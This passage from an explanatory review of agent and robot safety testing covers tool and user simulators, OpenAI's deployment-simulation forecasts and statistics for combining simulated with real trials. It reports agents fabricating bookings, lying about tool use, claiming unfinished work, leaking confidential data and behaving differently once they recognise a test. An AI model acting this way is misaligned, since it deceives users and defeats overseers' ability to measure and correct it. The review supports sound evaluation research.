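The agent deletes the oldest file, receives a confirmation, and lists the folder again to check. A real drive would now show two files. The simulator works only from the text of earlier calls, and if it overlooks the deletion, it may list all three again. The agent may conclude that the deletion failed and try a more forceful command that wipes the whole folder. The tester then records a destructive act that a consistent reply would not have provoked. If the simulator instead refuses permission for a deletion that the real drive would have allowed, the agent stops and passes the test,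 and the tester misses the harm it would have done.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) points out that the same call in the same state can get different replies. This would undermine an oracle planner, which could retry a call until a reply granted access it should not have.

Researchers have tried several remedies. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* stores the calls and replies for each task, so that a repeated call gets the same answer. *ToolOmni* (2026) first searches a collection of replies from real services and uses a simulator only if it finds no match. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the simulator a structured record of the session's state to read before each reply. The prompt tells the simulator not to invent files or values that the record doesn't support. But if the real environment would reveal information the simulator can't determine, the simulator makes up plausible content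 and notes the uncertainty. A tester could use those notes to find verdicts that depend on invented facts.

### Right reply, wrong state

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how well language models simulate tools, using 400 calls from 167 software environments. For each call, the model received the full state of the environment and the tool's program code, and had to predict both the reply and every change to the state. The researchers ran the real code to get the correct answers. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the seven models they tested:

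| Changes the call makes to the state | Reply exactly right | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

All seven models almost always left the state alone when a call shouldn't change it, but did much worse on calls that should. For calls that made three to six changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right reply but the wrong state at least 68% of the time. The agent has no sign that anything is wrong until a later call depends on the change.

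The test was easier than ordinary tool simulation in one way, because it gave the models the full state and the code, which most tool simulators don't receive. But the models answered without their step-by-step reasoning mode, and a single wrong character counted as a failure. Some stored values also depend on things the model may have no way of knowing, such as the time. Some of the errors would therefore make no difference to an agent, and the figures don't show how many.

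Alternatively, ordinary code can track the environment's state. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes environments built from code and a database as more reliable and consistent than replies generated purely by a language model. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety-testing framework, keeps the state of its simulated tools in memory and contacts no real service.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) checks its coded tools against the real ones. For each recorded call, it recreates the real tool's starting state, so that differences such as a missing user account don't count as faults in the code. On two measures of text similarity, tools built from recorded behaviour scored about three times as high as tools built from documentation alone, which tended to return generic error messages. *EnvSimBench* shows that similar wording is weaker evidence of accuracy than a correct state.

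### ToolEmu and HAICOSYSTEM

Testers have used language models to simulate tools in safety tests since at least 2023, when Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu. It let testers place agents in high-stakes situations, where a mistake could leak private data or lose money, without building the tools involved. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, citing Ruan and colleagues, gives a false positive rate of 31.2% for this kind of test, which does not count missed hazards.

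*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adopted ToolEmu's method and added simulated users, some of them malicious. In one of its 132 scenarios, smoke fills the kitchen of a smart home and the user tries to convince the agent that there is no fire. The user can't see the replies from the agent's tools, and the agent doesn't know what the user wants. GPT-4o played the user, wrote the tool replies and judged the result. Agents showed safety risks in 62% of the simulations, but the researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in real use.

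People then checked 100 randomly chosen simulations. They found the simulated user believable in 92 and the tool replies free of critical errors in 94, so at least 86 passed both checks. Experts separately checked the automatic judge and found it 90% accurate at identifying safety risks. This is better validation than most such tests have had. But a believable user may not be typical, and the checks didn't compare the simulations with what happened when the same agents worked with real users and tools.

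### Simulated users are too polite

Two groups made that comparison for customer-service agents, using tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle orders and bookings. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the language model that played the customer. The same agent succeeded in 67.0% of the retail tasks with one model as the customer and 75.9% with another.

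They then had people take the customer's place in 18 of the tasks, which they had sorted by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. The sorting may explain part of the rise from 0% to 30.8%, since an agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain that way.

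The simulated customers also matched some people better than others. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong.

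A simulated user who pushes back can expose a leak. In one task Baek and colleagues used, a simulated customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not disclose. The testers told the customer to be pushy. In Singapore's runs, two of the three agents broke at least one safety rule every time. A more polite customer might have accepted the first refusal, and the agents would have looked safer.

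Simulated users also made things up. In a flight-booking task, an agent correctly reported that it couldn't find the booking's confirmation. The simulated user replied with an invented confirmation number, flight times and price, and the agent carried on with the false details. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began acting like an assistant and offered to do the agent's work. These conversations generally recovered within a few turns, and this didn't seem to affect the scores.

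### Replaying real conversations

Testers don't have to invent the user's side of a conversation if they have records of real ones. OpenAI published a method based on this idea in June 2026, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call deployment simulation. To predict how a new model will behave in ChatGPT, they:

1. take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, with the conversation up to that point but without identifying details;
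2. remove the current model's reply and have the new model write its own;
3. run an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies;
4. have language-model graders count the known kinds, and use each rate as a forecast;
5. apply the same graders to real conversations after release and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, including hate speech, lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. They registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before the release. They then improved the method and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

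The best-known result is about predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Deployment simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused trouble before. These 13 cases cover only types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody can know in advance which types those will be. Over all 27 cases, deployment simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the challenging prompts in 16 (59%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses among the 13 cases concerned extremism, where the prompts had produced no failures from any of the models and so predicted no change.

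To measure how far off a forecast was, the researchers divide the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 alone give about the same median, but the range is wide:

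| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this happens was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted that the rate would triple.

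Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the worse direction for a safety test. The forecasts were also slightly worse on average than the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one, although they were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the replay system. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference came mainly from the replay system, which caused the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Testers could check any simulator the same way, by running an agent whose real behaviour they already know.

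Auditors outside OpenAI don't have its conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44. The replays still correctly predicted which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, which is useful but far from reliable.

### Replaying a coding agent's work

A chat reply usually changes nothing outside the conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change files and services. Recreating those files and services as they were is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on live systems would be dangerous.

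Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool simulator to replay about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent. GPT-5.5 took the place of GPT-5.4 as the agent, and another copy of GPT-5.4 wrote the tool replies. The simulator could draw on four sources:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get the identical reply;
- the code as it stood at the time, in a sandbox where the simulator could run commands;
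- a database of past tool calls and replies from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a *discriminator*, another model based on GPT-5.4, the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The score is the share of trials in which it picked the simulated one, so 50% means it did no better than chance. The score was 11.6% without the four sources and 49.5% with all of them.

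A score near 50% shows that this discriminator couldn't tell the difference, but a better one might. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator's and discriminator's instructions against each other. A realistic reply can still be wrong. If the simulator reports that a test suite passed when it would have failed, the session may look ordinary.

Evidence from behaviour is more relevant to safety. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones, and OpenAI describes them as "just, about, within error bars". The same model produced the original sessions and the replays, so this check doesn't show how well the method predicts the behaviour of a new model that takes different actions. The original session is also less useful in that case, because the new model makes tool calls that the session doesn't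 contain.

### What replay can't reveal

Rare harms are unlikely to appear in a sample of replayed conversations. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including one.

The ChatGPT forecasts also cover only one reply at a time. If the new model gives a user bad advice, the replay ends before the user acts on it. Early experiments with longer conversations didn't noticeably improve estimates of how often the model misbehaves, but those estimates didn't cover how much damage follows. Simulated tools have the same limitation. An email that the agent sends in a replay reaches nobody, so the tester doesn't learn what the recipient would have done.

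Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a more capable model. If only the new model can manage a bank account, few users will have asked the old one to do it. The researchers also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and several other kinds of traffic.

The graders also have to recognise misbehaviour. To detect some kinds, such as presenting invented facts as true, they rely on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

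### When the agent recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a fidelity problem because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, even if the simulation reproduces every file and reply accurately.

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 5% of the situations it believes are real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the tester will measure a rate of about 1%, no matter how many tests they run.

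Williams and colleagues looked for signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test, and searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment or about how people oversee it:

| Source of the conversation | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoned about an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
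|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

By all three measures, replayed conversations were much more like real use than the tests were. The detector seemed to rely mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". But a model that can spot a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. GPT-5.2 could identify every SWE-Bench task as a test when asked, yet it never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning. In the tests for scheming, where the model did mention it, the researchers' monitors more often judged that the awareness had influenced its behavior.

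The Singapore and Korea institutes tried to make their environments convincing by hiding local web addresses and file paths, because agents in earlier joint tests had reacted to obviously simulated tools. Baek and colleagues report that agents rarely said they were in a simulation, and only in one of the 12 tasks, the flight booking. After a payment card failed, one agent decided the site was probably a demonstration and looked for a test payment button.

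Recognizing a test doesn't always make an agent more careful. In another run of the same task, the booking site wouldn't open. The agent reasoned that it was in a "demo/test environment", made up the reservation details and started adding the flights to the user's calendar. If the site really was unavailable, the missing booking was an environment error, but the agent was still responsible for making up a reservation. We can't tell from this run whether it would have done so on a site it believed was real.

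## How can simulated and real trials be combined?

A simulated success rate may differ from the real one by an unknown amount, but a tester can use a few real trials to estimate the difference and correct for it. This works for a hand-written simulator, a video world model or a simulated user, as long as each real trial is paired with a simulated one that starts from the same situation.

### Correcting a simulated rate

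The tester draws situations at random from those the agent will meet in use. The agent attempts all of them in simulation and a random few in reality as well. Let $f$ be the simulated result in a situation and $Y$ the real one, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $n$ pairs and $N$ further situations that the agent attempts only in simulation, the estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

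The first term is the simulated success rate. The second is the average difference between real and simulated results (real minus simulated) over the pairs. The simulator's average is added in the first term and subtracted in the second, so its bias cancels on average, however large it is. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference* and the second term the *rectifier*.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 920 of 1,000 simulated trials, or 92%. In each of 50 other situations, it attempts the task once in simulation and once in reality. It succeeds in 45 of these simulated trials and 40 of the real ones. The average difference is $(40-45)/50 = -0.10$, so the estimated real success rate is $0.92 - 0.10 = 0.82$, or 82%.

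The estimate's *standard error*, the typical size of its random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}}.$$

The second variance depends on how often the two results within a pair disagree, which the totals of 45 and 40 don't reveal. Here are two ways the pairs could produce those totals:

| | 5 pairs disagree | 9 pairs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 40 | 38 |
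| Success only in simulation | 5 | 7 |
| Success only in reality | 0 | 2 |
| Failure in both | 5 | 3 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 4.3 points | 5.9 points |

The 50 real trials alone would give an estimate of 80% with a standard error of 5.7 points. With five disagreements, adding the simulator reduces the standard error to 4.3 points, about as much as running 35 more real trials would. Even an unlimited number of simulated trials would only reduce it to 4.2. With nine disagreements, adding the simulator makes the estimate less precise, although the simulated success rate is the same.

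Simulation reduces the number of real trials needed only when its outcomes agree with real outcomes on individual trials. Correlation and mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) across policies don't measure this agreement, because a simulator can rank policies perfectly without predicting which trials each one fails.

Even if a simulator has no errors, its results can differ from real ones by chance. If every attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, whatever the starting situation, the simulated and real results in a pair disagree $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the time. The standard error is then about 8 points. A simulator can help only if some situations are harder than others and the same ones are harder in the simulator.

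The tester also needs fresh pairs for each agent, because the simulator's error can differ between agents. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested video models on four robot policies, using a hand-written simulator in place of reality. The baseline models' predicted success rates followed the line $y = 0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true rate. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would therefore appear to succeed 91.4% of the time, and one that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 17.9%. A tester who measured the correction on the better policy would subtract 1.4 points from the worse policy's rate instead of 7.9.

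### A guarantee for small samples

A standard error can mislead when there are only a few dozen real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present SureSim, which turns the paired estimate into an interval. For any number of trials, this interval contains the real average score with at least the probability the tester chooses. This guarantee requires scores with known limits and situations drawn independently from the same distribution. An inaccurate simulator makes the interval wider but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

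The researchers tested SureSim on a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used software to generate a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, and they reproduced the robot, table and cameras in a physics simulator. They tested two policies. One was a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the other was π0, which they had trained further on seven objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

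To get closer agreement within pairs, they used the same random seed for the policy in both settings. They also averaged the simulated score over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one. Each test used 60 pairs:

| Policy | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
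| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The variances alone suggest that the simulations could reduce the number of real trials needed by almost half, but the gain is smaller because the interval is guaranteed to hold for small samples. Such an interval has to allow for extreme values that haven't appeared yet, and a difference between two scores can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score.

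In the third test, π0 had an average real score of 0.983. It failed so rarely that its real scores varied little, and the simulator did not predict the variation that remained. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so the simulations did not help. This is a bad sign for safety tests, where the agent rarely causes harm and the tester wants to know about the cases when it does.

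The experiments also may not have fully met SureSim's assumption that the additional simulated objects come from the same distribution as the paired ones. Because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, the researchers took the additional objects from a separate online library. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library's. The paired estimate was about 0.78, while the real trials averaged 0.825. Some or all of that gap may arise because the library's objects were harder, which the rectifier can't correct because it is calculated only from the paired objects.

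### Later methods

A tester can reduce the error from a poor simulator by multiplying its results by a weight between 0 and 1, a technique called *control variates*. In the example with nine disagreements, the best weight is about 0.44, which lowers the standard error from 5.9 to about 5.3 points. But the tester has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, which adds some error.

*Sim2Val* (2025) applies control variates to self-driving cars. Its simulator rebuilds scenes from driving logs, so each real scene has a close simulated copy. For the smallest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the correlation between the real and simulated values was 0.995. With 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated scenes, the interval was as narrow as 807 real scenes would have made it, so each extra simulated scene helped almost as much as a real one. Whether a robot arm will drop a cup is much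 harder to predict than this distance.

Badithela and colleagues warn that control-variate intervals have no guarantee for small samples. To test this, they treated one lighting setting of a simulator as reality and another as the simulation, so that they could compute the "real" average from many runs. As they added simulated trials, the control-variate intervals tended to miss that average more often.

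Engineers don't always have exact pairs, since their logs may come from an older policy, another city or a different robot. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on such logs to predict how each situation will turn out. The method then uses these predictions in place of the simulated results and corrects them with real trials that the network didn't train on. The logs can't bias the estimate, because they affect only the quality of the predictions. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, the method reduced the estimate's variance by up to 38.4%, equivalent to about 1.6 times as many real trials.

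Testers often want to stop early, for example when a robot starts behaving dangerously, but ordinary confidence intervals assume a number of trials fixed in advance. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, construct an interval that stays valid whenever the tester stops. It works by betting against each possible value $\mu_0$ of the real success rate:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
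2. Before each real trial, use the simulators' predictions to choose a stake $\lambda$.
3. After the trial, multiply the wealth by $1 + \lambda(y - \mu_0)$, where $y$ is the result.
4. Reject $\mu_0$ if the wealth ever reaches 20.

If $\mu_0$ is the true rate, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The values of $\mu_0$ that remain form a 95% interval.

If $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and a single simulator predicts a success rate of 0.9, Chen and Weng's formula gives a stake of 1.6. Each success then multiplies the wealth by 1.8, and six successes in a row are enough to reject 0.5. If the simulator had predicted 0.6, the stake would be 0.4 and rejecting 0.5 would take 17 successes in a row. A bad simulator wastes real trials but can't invalidate the interval. However, the method assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the same conditions, so the tester can't change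 the agent partway through.

### When no harm occurs

If each run causes harm with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ harmless runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no harm in 300 independent runs can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 1%. The rule applies only to the process that produced the runs, so 100,000 harmless simulated runs show, with the same confidence, that the rate in simulation is below about 0.003%, but they don't put a limit on the real rate.

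To get from one to the other, the tester can split real harm into two parts:

$$P(\text{real harm}) \le P(\text{simulated harm}) + P(\text{real harm but none in simulation}).$$

Only paired trials can put an upper bound on the second part. If 50 pairs contain no harm, the second part is below about 6% by the rule of three, so the bound on real harm is also about 6%. The 50 real trials alone would have given the same bound. To show this way that the real rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 real trials, however many simulated ones they ran.

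The paired estimate can hide this problem. Suppose 100 of 100,000 simulated runs are harmful, and all 50 pairs are harmless in both simulation and reality. Every difference is zero, so the formula gives an estimate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. But if the simulator misses a hazard that causes harm in 2% of real runs, the chance that none of the 50 pairs reveals it is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. In that case, the tester would report 0.1% when the true rate was about 2%. SureSim's interval avoids this false precision because it allows for differences that don't appear in the sample.

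Testers need fewer real trials if they concentrate them on dangerous situations. Suppose a person's hand is near the gripper in 1% of runs, and the robot never touches a dummy hand in 60 real trials of that situation. Contact then probably occurs in less than 5% of such runs, or less than 0.05% of all runs. Establishing the same bound with runs drawn at random from ordinary use would take 6,000 trials. The bound doesn't cover harm in the other 99% of runs, and the 1% figure has to come from real observation. A simulator or video model can help testers choose which situations to test this way.

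The calculation also has to account for how the situations were selected. If the tester chooses risky situations more often than they occur in use, each result from them needs a correspondingly smaller weight in the overall rate. *Importance sampling* applies the same idea inside a simulator. It reduces the number of simulated runs needed but doesn't make them more realistic. Badithela and colleagues mention earlier work that used it to test self-driving policies, but note that the real distribution of environments is hard to model.

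Testers can also measure near misses. Even if 50 pairs of real and simulated trials include no collisions, testers can compare the smallest distance between robot and person in the two trials of each pair. If the real distance is consistently 3 cm shorter, a simulated clearance of 2 cm is a warning that the real robot could hit the person. The 3 cm correction may fail in the rare runs that matter most, such as when a person moves suddenly.

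### Judging a simulator for a stated use

Spacecraft engineers can't run thousands of real trials either. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) sets out how to judge a simulation when important decisions depend on it. NASA developed the first version partly in response to findings from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*.

Under the standard, a simulation's credibility depends on its intended use. Developers record the decision the simulation will inform and its *domain of validation*, the range of inputs for which its results agree well with real data or an accepted substitute. Before each new use, engineers check it against the permissible uses.

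How strictly a project should follow the standard depends on the consequences of a wrong decision and how much the decision relies on the simulation, each rated on a five-point scale. If simulation were the only evidence that a household robot won't severely injure someone, the case would be among those NASA considers clear candidates for full compliance. With ample real-world test data, the decision would rely less on the simulation, and the case would no longer be in that group.

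Engineers also grade the evidence for the simulation. For validation, the levels are roughly:

| Level | How the simulation compares with reality |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | The underlying concept fits the problem and the available comparison data |
| 2 | Key results match data from a sufficiently similar system |
| 3 | All key results match the real system in a representative environment |
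| 4 | All results match the real system across its full range, in its real environment |

A robot simulator that researchers have checked only for task success would probably not reach level 3 for a safety test, where harm is a key result. NASA grades other factors separately, such as the quality of the input data and how much the results shift when the inputs change slightly. It advises against combining the grades, so a high grade for data can't make up for a low grade for validation.

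Engineers who use a simulation outside its domain of validation must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what likely effect. When they report to decision-makers, they must also give a numerical or verbal estimate of the uncertainty, or state clearly that none is available. But NASA sets no minimum grades and each project chooses its own thresholds, so a project can follow the standard and still rely on a weakly validated simulation, as long as it reports the weakness.

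Regulators now consider the credibility of simulation when approving automated vehicles. The European Union included this requirement in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, and UN News (2026) reports that their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

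GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that follows vehicle rules, describes a related UN proposal that requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing. The proposal also requires them to document the full safety argument and keep monitoring vehicles after deployment. Monitoring matters for rare harms because a fleet can accumulate far more real runs than any test programme, but it finds these harms only after people have been exposed to the risk.

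### Choosing between a simulator, a learned model and a real trial

The best starting point depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | Where to start | What reality still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Can any plan do the task safely? | A simulator with coded rules, or a planner in a learned model if there is none | Whether a plan found this way works |
| Which policy is better? | Whichever simulator or model has ranked similar policies correctly on similar tasks | The order of policies with close scores |
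| How often does the agent succeed? | Real trials with simulated counterparts | The size of the correction for this agent |
| What harm might the agent do? | A video model or tool simulator that can cover many unusual situations | Whether predicted harms are real, and what the model missed |
| Is a severe harm rare enough? | Real trials of the situations where it could happen | How often those situations occur in use |

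A learned model is a poor choice for proving a task impossible, because it may wrongly show an open route as closed. But it may be the only option where coding the rules is impractical. Ma and colleagues cite the cost of building a detailed simulated copy of each scene as a major drawback of conventional simulators.

The savings in real trials alone may not justify building a simulator. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier robot evaluation in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes per run. At that rate, SureSim saved about half an hour of robot trials for π0 and three or four hours for the diffusion policy, whose score for each object came from five real runs. Preparing 3D models of 120 objects and calibrating the scene could easily take longer. Building a simulator makes more sense if developers will test many policies in it or also need it to search for hazards.

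A small pilot can prevent much of the waste. The tester runs perhaps 20 pairs of real and simulated trials and checks whether the differences within pairs vary less than the real results do. If they don't, thousands more simulations won't improve the estimate, and the money is better spent on real trials or on fixing the simulator. For a learned model, the pilot should include some failed attempts, since the tester would otherwise miss successes that the model hallucinates.

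When a single failure in a real trial could kill someone, the tester can use a dummy, a blunt blade or a slower robot instead. Each substitute makes the trial differ from real use in its own way, and that difference still has to be tested. For example, a robot that stops safely at half speed may not stop in time at full speed. If no safe trial can test the difference, the developer can limit the robot to the tested speed or keep people out of its reach.
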